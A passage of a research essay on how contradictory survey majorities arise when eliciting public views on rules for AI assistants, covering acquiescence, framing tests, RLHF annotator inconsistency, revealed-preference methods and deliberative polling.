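This reading would fail if the same people gave opposite answers to two questions that had the same content and options. In the assistant example, a company could ask people whether they agree that the assistant should make a transfer that will probably cost the user most of her savings, when the only alternative is to refuse. It could then ask them to choose between making the transfer and refusing. Anyone who agreed with making it and then chose refusal would be contradicting themselves. If enough people did so to reverse the majority, differences in meaning could not explain the reversal.

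Some existing results come close. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often reversed their preference between the same two bets. In the version of the disease problem that McKenzie's team ran, about 20% of participants switched between the two descriptions, but a majority chose the certain outcome both times, 71% when the problem was about lives saved and 55% when it was about deaths. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a difficult comprehension question.

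The crime experiment is harder to explain with the discursive dilemma, which requires at least three connected statements and can't produce majorities for two statements that contradict each other. Anyone who thinks individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions must reject the opposite statement, so consistent people with fixed beliefs could not have given both statements a majority. Acquiescence is a much more plausible explanation.

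A defender could still reply that each statement conveyed some information about crime and changed what people believed. But someone could say this about any pair of questions, so the reply makes a testable prediction only if the defender names the information in advance. For example, if people infer from the forced choice that users often face serious harm, telling everyone how often this happens should shrink the gap between the two results, much as knowing about basketball weakened the effect of "made" and "missed".

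## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A company with two opposite majorities can find out what caused them by changing its survey one feature at a time. Five additions to the survey would help to separate the four explanations: repeating an identical item, giving both items to the same people, reversing the statement, describing the same stakes and alternatives in both items, and asking people for their reasons. The explanations predict different results:

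| Test | Random error | Ambivalence | Faulty format | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an identical item | Many people change their answer | People with reasons on both sides change most | Few change | Few change |
| Give the same people both items | Many reject the statement, then choose the user's wishes | A few do | Almost nobody does | Almost nobody does |
| Reverse the statement | Agreement with the two versions adds up to about 100% | 100% or somewhat more | Well over 100% | About 100% |
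| Equalize stakes and alternatives | Any gap comes and goes by chance | The gap shrinks | The gap remains | The gap disappears |
| Ask for reasons | Few reasons, or none | Reasons for both sides | Reasons that fit only one of the two answers | A condition or an exception |

Real results will probably be a mixture of these columns.

### Running the tests

The company should repeat both items, because one may produce much less stable answers than the other. Stable answers alone won't show that a question is fair.

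When the same people answer both items, the most informative group is those who do not agree that the assistant should follow the user's wishes but then choose those wishes over protection. People who want a rule with an exception for harm would not answer this way, nor would people who agree with every statement, but people who make mistakes would. If answers to the two items were unrelated, about 13% of people would give this pair of answers (32% of 42%). If 23% changed their answer whenever the company repeated an item, mistakes would put about 8% of people in this group even if nobody held this pair of views, so the company should compare its result with 8% rather than zero.

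Half of the sample should see the statement first, and the other half should see the forced choice first. The company can then compare only the first answers, as in a split-ballot experiment, and see whether thinking about harm first makes people agree less with the statement. Ambivalent people should be especially likely to shift.

Reversing the statement measures acquiescence imperfectly, because each version may bring to mind reasons to agree with it, which would also push the total above 100%. The company can partly check this by asking about a pair of opposite statements on an unrelated subject, because people who agree with anything should agree with those too.

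To find out how much of the 26-point gap each feature causes, the company could give random groups a series of versions that differ in one respect at a time. Suppose it got these results:

| Version of the question | In favor of the user's wishes |
|---|---|
| The original statement | 68% |
| The average for the statement and its exact opposite | 64% |
| The same, but naming the likely loss and saying that the assistant would otherwise refuse | 46% |
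| A forced choice between the same transfer and the same refusal | 42% |

Acquiescence would explain 4 points of the gap, the missing information about stakes and alternatives would explain 18, and the forced choice would explain the last 4. With 1,000 people in each group, chance could move each step by about 4 points in either direction. The 18-point step would be clear, but the company would need roughly 2,500 people per group to detect a 4-point step reliably.

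The 18-point step still has two possible explanations. Mentioning the loss may change the situation people are judging, or it may remind them of a reason they already had. To tell which is right, the company could describe the same transfer, loss and alternative to everyone. Before asking for their judgment, it could ask half of the sample how much they value making their own decisions and the other half how much they value financial security. This opening question adds no facts, so it should hardly affect people with a settled rule, while ambivalent people should lean toward whichever value they have just considered.

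The company should ask for reasons only after people have answered, because Zaller and Feldman found signs that stopping to think first can make answers less stable. Someone who writes "it depends how much she could lose" probably wants an exception, and someone who writes "I just picked one" may have no opinion. But people can invent a good reason for a careless answer, so the company should use the reasons alongside the other tests.

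### Four kinds of answers in AI training data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, applied some of these tests to data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. They argue that developers have put great effort into combining people's judgments without first checking whether those judgments are preferences at all. They sort annotators' responses into four categories and recommend a different treatment for each:

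| Category | What it means | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no real preference | Exclude the response or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the response with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstood the task or did not read carefully | Fix the task or screen annotators |
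| Genuine preference | The response reflects the annotator's values or tastes | Use it for training |

None of these categories covers two questions that differ in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues do discuss a related difficulty, where one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give stable answers, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference. Developers would have to interview annotators or compare how different groups use the word.

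To study repeated ratings, the researchers used PRISM, whose participants also scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35 points. They classified 25 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

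One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain it. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In one case they called a measurement artifact, the chatbot had only repeated the user's words, and an annotator scored the reply 91 once and 50 another time.

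The 57% is a share of the 44 inconsistent pairs. It doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues did not classify ratings that stayed the same. The sample is also small enough for one person to affect the result, since someone who gives a single greeting three different scores can account for three of the 44 pairs.

The classification also depends heavily on judgment. The researchers classified all 18 pairs about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and they take this as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But they identified non-attitudes partly by asking whether the content gave people any plausible basis for a preference, so this result was almost guaranteed. They found no non-attitudes among the 18 pairs about opinions, values or tasks such as creative writing, which is more relevant to a company writing a specification. However, only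 four of those pairs involved moral or political values, and the researchers relied on the same judgments to classify them.

More broadly, the paper reports that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In more than half of those 136 pairs, the two chatbot responses were not identical, so some people may simply have liked one response better.

### Similar requests with different ratings

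To study wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so the researchers looked for similar requests and judged three pairs to be equivalent. In 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other. In 16.7%, they were more than 30 points apart. The three pairs gave quite different results:

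| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, more than a fifth of people gave two very different ratings, yet the averages barely differed because changes in opposite directions canceled out. Random error could produce this result. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, so something about the second request made people rate it as less harmful. The researchers attribute both results to constructed preferences. But they can't tell how many people would have changed their ratings anyway, because they didn't repeat any request with the same wording.

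Some pairs may also differ in meaning. One Goldman Sachs request is about which degrees senior executives usually hold, while the other is about where the current chief executive went to college. The reactor requests describe the danger in different technical terms, and someone who knows about reactors might sincerely consider one more dangerous. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent checks would make the results more convincing.

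### What filtering removes

Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. To measure consistency, the researchers had language models sort the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. They then compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests that person had rated. The half of annotators whose ratings varied less within themes, relative to the random sets, counted as consistent. They rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did.

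Someone can score high on this measure without contradicting herself. An annotator who gave every privacy request an 80 and every financial request a 20 would look perfectly consistent. Another who rated a harmless question about privacy differently from a plan to stalk a neighbor would look less consistent, although she may have read the requests more carefully.

The verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The researchers do not report results for randomly chosen halves, which would show how many verdicts change simply because the pool is different. They say nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

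Filtering can do more damage when people have good reasons for answering differently. Suppose that in the assistant example, the 26% who agree with the statement and then choose protection all want a compromise rule, with an exception for harm. A company that removed them as inconsistent would remove everyone who prefers the compromise. That would leave the 42% who want unconditional obedience and the 32% who want routine overruling, so the company would report a 57% majority for obedience.

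Ghafouri and colleagues do not recommend removing people with constructed preferences. But their cheapest check, repeating 5% to 8% of an annotator's items, can't distinguish these people from those with no preference. In their example, this check adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. For important datasets, they also suggest rewording 10% to 15% of items. The most thorough version includes interviews with 10 to 20 annotators and roughly doubles the cost. A company that can't afford all this could at least give inconsistent answers less weight instead of deleting them, and report the result both ways.

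### What inconsistent answers can still reveal

Economists have the same difficulty when people's choices depend on how the options are presented. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows that such choices can still reveal something about what people want, even if each person chooses only once. Goldin and Reck define a frame as a feature of the decision that can affect what people choose but not what they prefer.

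One of their examples is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out to refuse. Then 40% said yes when the default was no, and 35% said no when the default was yes. If nobody rejects an option because it is the default, these customers would give the same answer under either policy, and the remaining 25% go along with whatever the default is.

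The same reasoning works for the assistant example if the statement pulls people only toward the user's wishes and the forced choice pulls them only toward protection. The 42% who chose the user's wishes in the forced choice would then favor them in either format. The 32% who did not agree with the statement would favor protection in either format, and the other 26% would follow the format. The share of consistent people who favor the user's wishes is

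42 / (42 + 32) ≈ 57%.

With 1,000 people in each half of the sample, sampling error could move this by about three points in either direction. So a majority of consistent people favor the user's wishes, but consistent people make up only 74% of the public. The other 26% follow the format. If none of them really favor the user's wishes, the share for the whole public is 42%, and if all of them do, it is 68%. It reaches half if about 31% of them do.

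Averaging the company's two results instead would give 55%. Goldin and Reck note that averaging two wordings pulls a result toward 50%, because people who follow the frame add equally to both sides. They point out that this pull could decide a referendum that needs more than a simple majority to pass.

### Four assumptions

The 57% depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means in the assistant example |
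|---|---|
| The frame doesn't affect what people want | Both items ask about the same conflict and offer the same options |
| The frame is unrelated to who the respondents are | Chance decides who sees which item |
| Consistent people choose what they want | Nobody gives the same mistaken answer in both formats |
| The frame pushes everyone it affects the same way | Nobody rejects the statement and then chooses the user's wishes |

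A company can satisfy the assumption about respondents by assigning the items at random. The other three assumptions are harder to defend for question formats than for defaults. A default leaves the available outcomes unchanged, but the company's forced choice mentions harm and its statement does not. Goldin and Reck explain that someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer has not shown a framing effect, because the season can change what she wants. If the two items likewise concern different situations, people whose answers appear to follow the format may have clear and stable views, and the 57% does not measure anything useful.

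Guessing undermines two of the assumptions. Someone who flips a coin for each item has a one in four chance of looking like a consistent supporter of the user's wishes, and the same chance of giving the pair of answers that the method assumes nobody gives.

People could also give that pair of answers deliberately, rejecting the statement because it sounds too absolute and then choosing the user's wishes because "protecting the user" sounds patronizing. If the company can't rule this out, 57% becomes the minimum share of consistent people who favor the user's wishes, and the range for the whole public widens from 42–68% to 10–100%. At the extreme, all 32% who rejected the statement would choose the user's wishes in the forced choice. Only 10% would then favor those wishes in both formats, and nobody would favor protection in both.

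Asking the same people both questions would narrow the range by showing how many give this pair of answers. If 8% did, and none of them were guessing or making mistakes, between 34% and 76% of the public would favor the user's wishes.

### Estimating what everyone wants

To say more about the whole public, a researcher needs to know how people who follow the frame differ from those who don't. Goldin and Reck studied this with pension data from a large American company, where 49.1% of new employees joined the plan when they had to opt in and 85.9% when they were enrolled unless they opted out. This implies that 63.2% would have made the same choice either way, and that 77.7% of these consistent employees preferred to join.

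Groups with more consistent employees showed a stronger preference for joining, so the employees who followed the default were probably less keen to join. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 75% of all employees preferred to join. Another model, which assumed that employees in the same group differ in consistency only because some have more at stake, gave 69%. The employer could conclude that most employees wanted the pension without knowing which model was right.

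The method can still give the wrong answer if people make the same mistake under both defaults. Some young, low-paid employees may have stayed out of the plan under either default because they gave too little weight to the future, in which case their consistent choice was not what they wanted. Goldin and Reck found some evidence against this. Groups that seemed less interested in joining were also more likely to leave the company within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions.

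Researchers can also change how strongly the format affects people, for example by varying time pressure. Suppose the company gave a random half of its respondents more time, and agreement with the statement fell from 68% to 60% while the share choosing the user's wishes rose from 42% to 44%. The consistent share would rise from 74% to 84%, and only 2 of the 10 added points would favor the user's wishes. If all of the 26% who had followed the format split the same way, about 47% of the public would favor the user's wishes and a majority would favor protection. But people who need only a little more time may differ from those who would follow the format anyway, so this estimate could easily be wrong.

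### Counting only choices that hold across frames

Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more cautious standard in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009). Roughly, an option counts as better for a person only if she never chooses the alternative when both are available. When her choices conflict, they would have policymakers "live with whatever ambiguity remains". In the assistant example, they would draw a conclusion about the 42% and the 32%, but not about the 26%. To apply the standard to individuals, the company would have to give the same people both items.

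Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to exclude choices that people made while confused or manipulated, but want them to justify doing so. A company could reasonably exclude answers to a question that many people misread. It would have a much weaker case for excluding the forced choice just because it preferred the result from the statement.

They also suggest deciding what counts as a frame by imagining that someone else makes the decision for the person. If an official picks a car for someone, the car is still red or green, so color is part of what the person gets. The time when she would have chosen is no longer part of the decision, so it counts as a condition of choosing.

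When a company writes a rule for an assistant, the survey's agree-disagree scale and order of options don't carry over into the rule, but the user can still lose their savings. By this standard, the response format is a frame but the risk of serious harm is not. The company's two items differ in both response format and risk.

The company should therefore equalize the stakes before using either method, and this could reverse its conclusion. In the versions above, 46% favored the user's wishes when the statement named the loss and the alternative, and 42% did so in the matching forced choice. Under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, 96% of people would be consistent, and 44% of those would favor the user's wishes. Between 42% and 46% of the whole public would favor them, so a majority would favor refusing this transfer whatever the inconsistent 4% want.

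### Is there a true preference underneath?

Any estimate of what the people who follow the format really want assumes that they want something definite. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that economists have no good reason to assume this. They criticize preference purification, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without them. In their view, economists who use this approach imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of human psychology, and never explain how that agent would form its preferences.

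In one experiment, students who had received a free coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when deciding whether to sell it. Students who chose between getting a mug and getting money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational, but the results don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues also imagine SuperReasoner, who is like an ordinary man called Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if the cafeteria displays it prominently, and they ask whether the display would affect SuperReasoner too. He would know more about nutrition and find it easier to stick to a diet. But it isn't obvious that he could work out by reasoning how much to enjoy cake, or that better reasoning would stop a prominent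 display from making him want it.

Similarly, a respondent could fully understand both of the company's items and still care more about freedom when she reads one and more about loss when she reads the other. She would not have made a mistake that better reasoning could correct. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the prices are complicated. But autonomy and protection have no common measure that would show one of her answers to be a mistake.

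This objection applies more to the 42–68% range than to the 57%. The range assumes that everyone prefers one option or the other, while the 57% covers only people whose answers are the same in both formats. Goldin and Reck accept that someone who doubts whether inconsistent people have relevant preferences can use the 57% alone. However, the people it covers are consistent only across the survey's two formats, and another wording might change some of their answers.

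Bernheim and Rangel say they avoid the problem by relying on choices rather than hidden preferences. Infante and colleagues think Bernheim and Rangel's basic standard is unhelpful when choices conflict, and that excluding suspect choices is another form of purification.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended purification. As Infante and colleagues describe his view, a preference is a judgment that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, so it is open to reasoning in a way that a mere feeling is not. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification differently, by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is about how people reason, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can make sense of purification without an inner rational agent. On this view, a company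 could ask whether a respondent's answers fit together without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her.

This is a good reply to the charge of bad psychology, but the company can't use it to decide which answer to keep. If someone's two answers about the same transfer conflict, she could become consistent by giving up either one.

Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by three other economists, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, for a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. The best remedy would have been to ask her in an interview to reconsider those answers. Since the doctor can't do that now, the three economists would correct the answers with a mathematical model of known biases.

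A company writing a specification can usually go back to its respondents. It could show a respondent both of her answers, describe the retirement transfer, and ask what she wants the assistant to do. She should also be able to propose another rule or say that she has no preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking people for their preferences helps to shape them, so she might form her view during the interview. The company should therefore keep its own opinion out of the interview and ask her again a few weeks later.

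## Whether deliberative polling resolves the contradiction

Showing people their conflicting answers gives them a chance to reconsider. A Deliberative Poll also gives them balanced information and time to discuss it with each other. Researchers survey a random sample before and after the discussion. The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the method because, as Converse had argued, many people have hardly thought about the questions pollsters ask them. The two majorities in the assistant example might disappear by the second survey if they come from people who never considered the conflict.

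### A weekend in Manchester

The first Deliberative Poll took place in Manchester, England, in April 1994, and dealt with crime. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the method. Interviewers questioned 869 people from a random sample of registered voters, then invited them to a weekend of discussion, with a free hotel room and £50. The 301 people who attended were very similar to those who stayed at home, although they knew slightly more about law and politics.

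Before the weekend, participants received a booklet that set out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. In Manchester, the organizers assigned them at random to 20 small groups with trained moderators, who made sure that competing arguments were heard. Participants spent five and a half hours in these groups, three hours questioning experts, and two hours questioning politicians from the three main parties. On Sunday they filled out the same questionnaire they had completed at the start.

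Many later polls added a control group, usually a separate random sample that answers the questions at about the same time as the participants but does not attend. If both groups change their views, the cause is probably something outside the event, such as the news. In *The Academic debate*, Fishkin and Luskin describe a poll with an extra questionnaire on arrival, which lets researchers separate what people learned at home from what they learned during the weekend. The 1994 poll had no control group and no questionnaire on arrival.

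### What Fishkin claims for the method

An ordinary poll measures what the public thinks now. Fishkin and his colleagues say a Deliberative Poll shows what the public would think if people knew more and thought harder about the issue. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling?* refers to "rational ignorance", the idea that one person's opinion has so little influence that studying an issue isn't worth the time. People therefore have little reason to confront trade-offs. This explanation fits the company's rating item well, since respondents could agree that an assistant should follow the user's wishes without considering how that might harm her.

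Luskin and colleagues claim only that participants end up more like ideal citizens than they were before, because a weekend can't make up for a lifetime of inattention. They suggest that the direction opinion moves may matter more than where it ends up. For example, if support for following the user's wishes fell from 68% to 60%, people who knew more than the participants might support it even less. But the researchers admit that still more information could move opinion back the other way.

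The method's developers also produced much of the evidence for it. Deliberative Polling is a registered trademark, and fees from the trademark helped fund research at a University of Texas center that Fishkin directed. This makes control groups and independent studies more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Do participants change their minds?

Average opinion changed by a statistically significant amount on 35 of the 52 items in the 1994 poll. Some changes reversed a majority. Kirby reported in *The Independent*, which co-sponsored the event, that the share of participants who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%.

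Changes in individual answers are weaker evidence than changes in the average. On a typical item, slightly more than half of the participants gave a different answer the second time, but people also change their answers when nobody has told them anything new. Over half of Jenke and King's respondents did so within minutes on a question with a seven-point scale. In Manchester, only 58% gave the same answer about the death penalty both times, even though average support hardly moved. Much of that movement could be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for a change in the average, because random errors should affect both questionnaires about equally.

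Luskin and colleagues found some signs that learning caused the changes. They sorted most of the items into five subjects. On four of these, people who answered every factual question correctly at the end had moved 7% to 10% of the scale further than people who got them all wrong. The small groups had a weaker effect, since moving someone from the group with the lowest average to the group with the highest would have shifted their final opinion by only about 4% of the scale. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls, and found that opinions within groups did not routinely become more alike or more extreme.

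Researchers are less sure why people change their minds. The political scientist David Sanders studied Europolis, a European Union-wide Deliberative Poll with a control group. He found that participants' views changed, but none of the five explanations he tested could account for the change. A company could therefore be fairly confident that deliberation changes opinions, but it couldn't say that better information was the reason.

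### Contradictions that survived the weekend

A Deliberative Poll can change opinions and still leave them contradictory. The 1994 questionnaire makes it possible to check, because it covered similar ideas in different ways. On most items people answered on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more support and 3 as the midpoint. These are the average answers to five of the items:

| Item | Before | After |
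|---|---|---|
| Punish criminals, as opposed to reforming them | 3.29 | 2.97 |
| Prisons should reform, not just punish | 3.99 | 4.06 |
| Tougher sentences | 4.15 | 3.92 |
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| Send fewer people to prison | 2.79 | 3.14 |

Two days of discussion did not remove the difference between the question formats. Afterward, participants were almost evenly balanced when they had to weigh punishment against reform, but still leaned strongly toward both tougher sentences and prisons that reform people when they judged one idea at a time. Fathom's respondents similarly rated most principles as important, then split over which should take priority.

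The last two rows are more surprising. Before the weekend, participants leaned toward sending more offenders to prison and against sending fewer. Afterward, they leaned slightly toward both. If the items were exact opposites on the same scale, the two averages should add up to 6. The totals were 6.47 before the weekend and 6.33 after it, so any general tendency to agree had barely weakened. Before the weekend, opinion was too lopsided for such a tendency to put both averages on the side of agreement. Once opinion moved toward the middle, even a small tendency was enough.

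Deliberation could therefore create contradictory majorities. Acquiescence is most likely to produce them when the public is evenly divided, as in Schuman and Presser's crime experiment, and learning the other side's arguments may divide people more evenly. The 1994 results are only suggestive, because an average above the midpoint does not necessarily mean that a majority agreed, and the two items may not have been exact opposites.

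The two views can also be consistent. Someone who wants longer sentences for violent criminals and no prison for petty thieves could support both "more" and "fewer" while thinking of different people. Support for sending only hardened or dangerous criminals to prison rose from 3.07 to 3.44. An assistant that follows the user's wishes except when serious harm is likely applies the same kind of rule.

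Participants' views on general principles and specific rules sometimes moved in opposite directions. By the end, participants were more willing to protect a suspect's right to silence, and less willing to let the police bend the rules or to convict someone on a confession alone. But they also became more likely to agree that court rules should be "less on the side of the accused".

The question format even affected whether deliberation appeared to raise or lower support for securing property as a way to reduce crime. Participants rated ways of reducing crime and also picked the three most effective from a list of six. The rating for people making their property more secure fell from 4.26 to 4.11. But a similar option on the list, people taking responsibility for their property, rose from 1.64 to 1.90 on a scale where a first choice scored 4 and an unchosen option scored 1. Both changes were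 statistically significant. One explanation is that participants lost much of their faith in reducing unemployment and poverty, which had been the top choice on the list, and this left room for other options.

### Making options easier to put in order

Deliberation seems more useful for a different kind of contradiction, the Condorcet cycle, in which every option loses to another. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, studied this with nine Deliberative Polls in which people ranked options on 13 issues.

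Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Majorities then can't form a cycle, and the favorite of the person in the middle beats every other option.

In the earlier example with Dana, Eli and Farah, we can place the assistant's options on a line from complying, to warning before complying, to refusing. Dana likes complying best, then warning, then refusing, which fits the line. Eli's ranking fits too, because he puts warning first. Farah wants the assistant to refuse but ranks complying second and warning last, so her support falls and then rises along the line. If a discussion convinced her that complying with a warning is better than complying without one, she would move warning to second place. Warning would then beat both complying and refusing by two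 votes to one, even though nobody had changed their favorite.

Real publics rarely fit a line perfectly, so List and colleagues measured

*S* = *m*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of people and *m* is the largest number whose rankings fit a single line. In the example, *S* rises from 2/3 to 1. It can't fall below 2/3 with three options (or 1/3 with four) if nobody ranks two options equally, so a fairly high score can mean little.

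On average, *S* rose by 0.10 across the 13 issues. The increase depended on how much attention the issue had already received:

| Type of issue | Number of issues | Average change in *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Little attention, such as electricity policy in Texas | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate attention, such as general goals for electricity | 3 | +0.116 |
| A lot of attention, such as the future of the British monarchy | 3 | −0.006 |

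List and colleagues suggest that people had already discussed the well-known issues in everyday life, so the weekend added little. The increase was also larger among participants who knew more at the end (0.147) than among those who knew less (0.052), which suggests that learning contributed to it.

*Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment within one of the polls, in New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the participants discussed an airport expansion first and the sharing of tax revenue second, while the others did the reverse. According to List and colleagues, the results suggest that most of the improvement came from the discussions at the event and not from reading beforehand.

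Participants did not become more united. The share with the same favorite option tended to fall slightly, and List and colleagues' measure of agreement rose on only four of the 13 issues. Participants seem to have come to understand better what they disagreed about.

Questions about when an AI assistant should overrule its user seem well suited to deliberative polling, because few people have discussed them at length and the possible rules run fairly naturally from full obedience to refusal. In the Deliberative Polls, *S* rose most on the sharing of tax revenue, an issue with both features. But deliberation can't reconcile the company's 68% and 58%. Those results come from two questions, only one of which mentions harm, and making people's rankings more orderly won't remove that difference.

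### Counterarguments and private reflection

Discussion may help more directly if the contradiction is a framing effect. Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, found that framing effects shrink when people hear counterarguments or discuss the problem with others. Participants in a Deliberative Poll do both, and someone who has spent a morning hearing about freedom and loss is less likely to overlook one when a survey item mentions only the other.

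If thinking about reasons were enough, a company could ask respondents to write their reasons down instead of paying for a deliberative weekend. Blumenau (2025) tested this in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* with more than 4,000 people in the United Kingdom. Half explained their reasons before answering questions on six political issues, and the others only answered the questions. He surveyed them again later.

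Giving reasons had almost no effect on how stable people's answers were or how much they disagreed. It made their views on different issues slightly more consistent in one sample but not in a second. These results count against the idea that people give conflicting answers mainly because they haven't stopped to think. They also suggest that whatever a Deliberative Poll achieves comes from the information, the other participants or the experts.

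### Deliberation about AI

AI companies have begun to commission this kind of event. *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines projects by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has worked repeatedly with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a forum they held together on AI chatbots. An earlier Stanford poll on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) involved more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page.

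In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that 503 people from India and the United States took part, and that Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in the project. The lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says the forum was for decisions with "difficult tradeoffs with no simple answers".

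The retirement transfer is the kind of decision such an agent would face. But one of the forum's two guiding questions was where users see the most value in AI agents, which is closer to market research than to writing rules.

Combining results from different countries can also produce a majority that misrepresents one of them. Suppose half the participants were Indian and half were American, and 70% of the Indians but only 45% of the Americans wanted agents to follow the user's wishes. The combined result would be 57.5% in favor, although most of the Americans were not. A company that sells the same agent in both countries would need to see the two results separately.

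The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran another Deliberative Poll in October 2025, this time about public policy. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law, with control groups for comparison. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, so the results are of little help in deciding how a chatbot should behave.

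All events like this have small samples, which is a weakness, because weekends of discussion are expensive. Chance can move a result by about 7 percentage points in either direction with 202 people and by about 14 with 52, so a 58% majority in the Colorado group of 52 would be compatible with an evenly divided state. Researchers can measure changes within a group more precisely, because the same people answer twice, but the level of support remains uncertain.

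### Briefing people online

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a much cheaper method. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the questionnaire for its survey, cited earlier in connection with AI companies' training data. The 1,202 adults surveyed spent about 20 minutes reading background information and opposing arguments and judging several proposals. They did this alone, with no discussion and no experts to question.

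One proposal would require AI programs to pass tests before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, and rated how convincing each one was. Each of the ten convinced a majority. For example, an argument about a program that had wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud convinced 84%, and the warning that officials would build their own biases into the tests convinced 69%. At least 53% must have found both convincing (84 + 69 − 100).

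Majorities found the arguments on both sides convincing, yet when respondents had to decide, 79% favored the tests and 20% opposed them. In Ross's terms, people accepted that there were reasons on both sides and then judged which were stronger. Some of the agreement with both arguments was probably shallow, since the respondents came from opt-in panels and "somewhat convincing" is an easy answer. The gap between the arguments was wider among strong answers, with 47% finding the fraud argument very convincing and 25% saying the same of the bias argument.

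The question format still affected the results after the briefing. Respondents first rated how acceptable each proposal was from 0 to 10, with 5 labeled "just tolerable", and then answered a yes-or-no question about whether they favored it. One proposal would require companies to tell the government how they trained their AI. Among political independents, only 46% rated it above 5 and another 26% rated it exactly 5, but 61% favored it in the yes-or-no question. Many of those who rated it 5 presumably chose "favor" because they found it tolerable. An analyst could report that most independents supported the proposal, or that fewer than half found it better than tolerable.

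The survey can't show what the briefing changed, because nobody gave an opinion on the proposals before reading the arguments. A company that copied the method could easily fix this by giving a random half of its sample the same questions without the briefing. It could also vary the order of the arguments, because in the debate about testing, each argument in favor came before the reply to it.

### Who writes the briefing?

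The people who prepare a briefing can influence the result as much as the people who write the questions. In Manchester, experts who defended the rights of suspects asked participants to imagine that the police had wrongly accused them. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that the later shift toward protecting these rights may have been partly due to framing. A briefing on AI assistants could describe a woman who loses her savings because her assistant obeyed her, or one who misses a good investment because her assistant wrongly refused to make it. Both examples would be fair, but the more vivid one might decide the vote.

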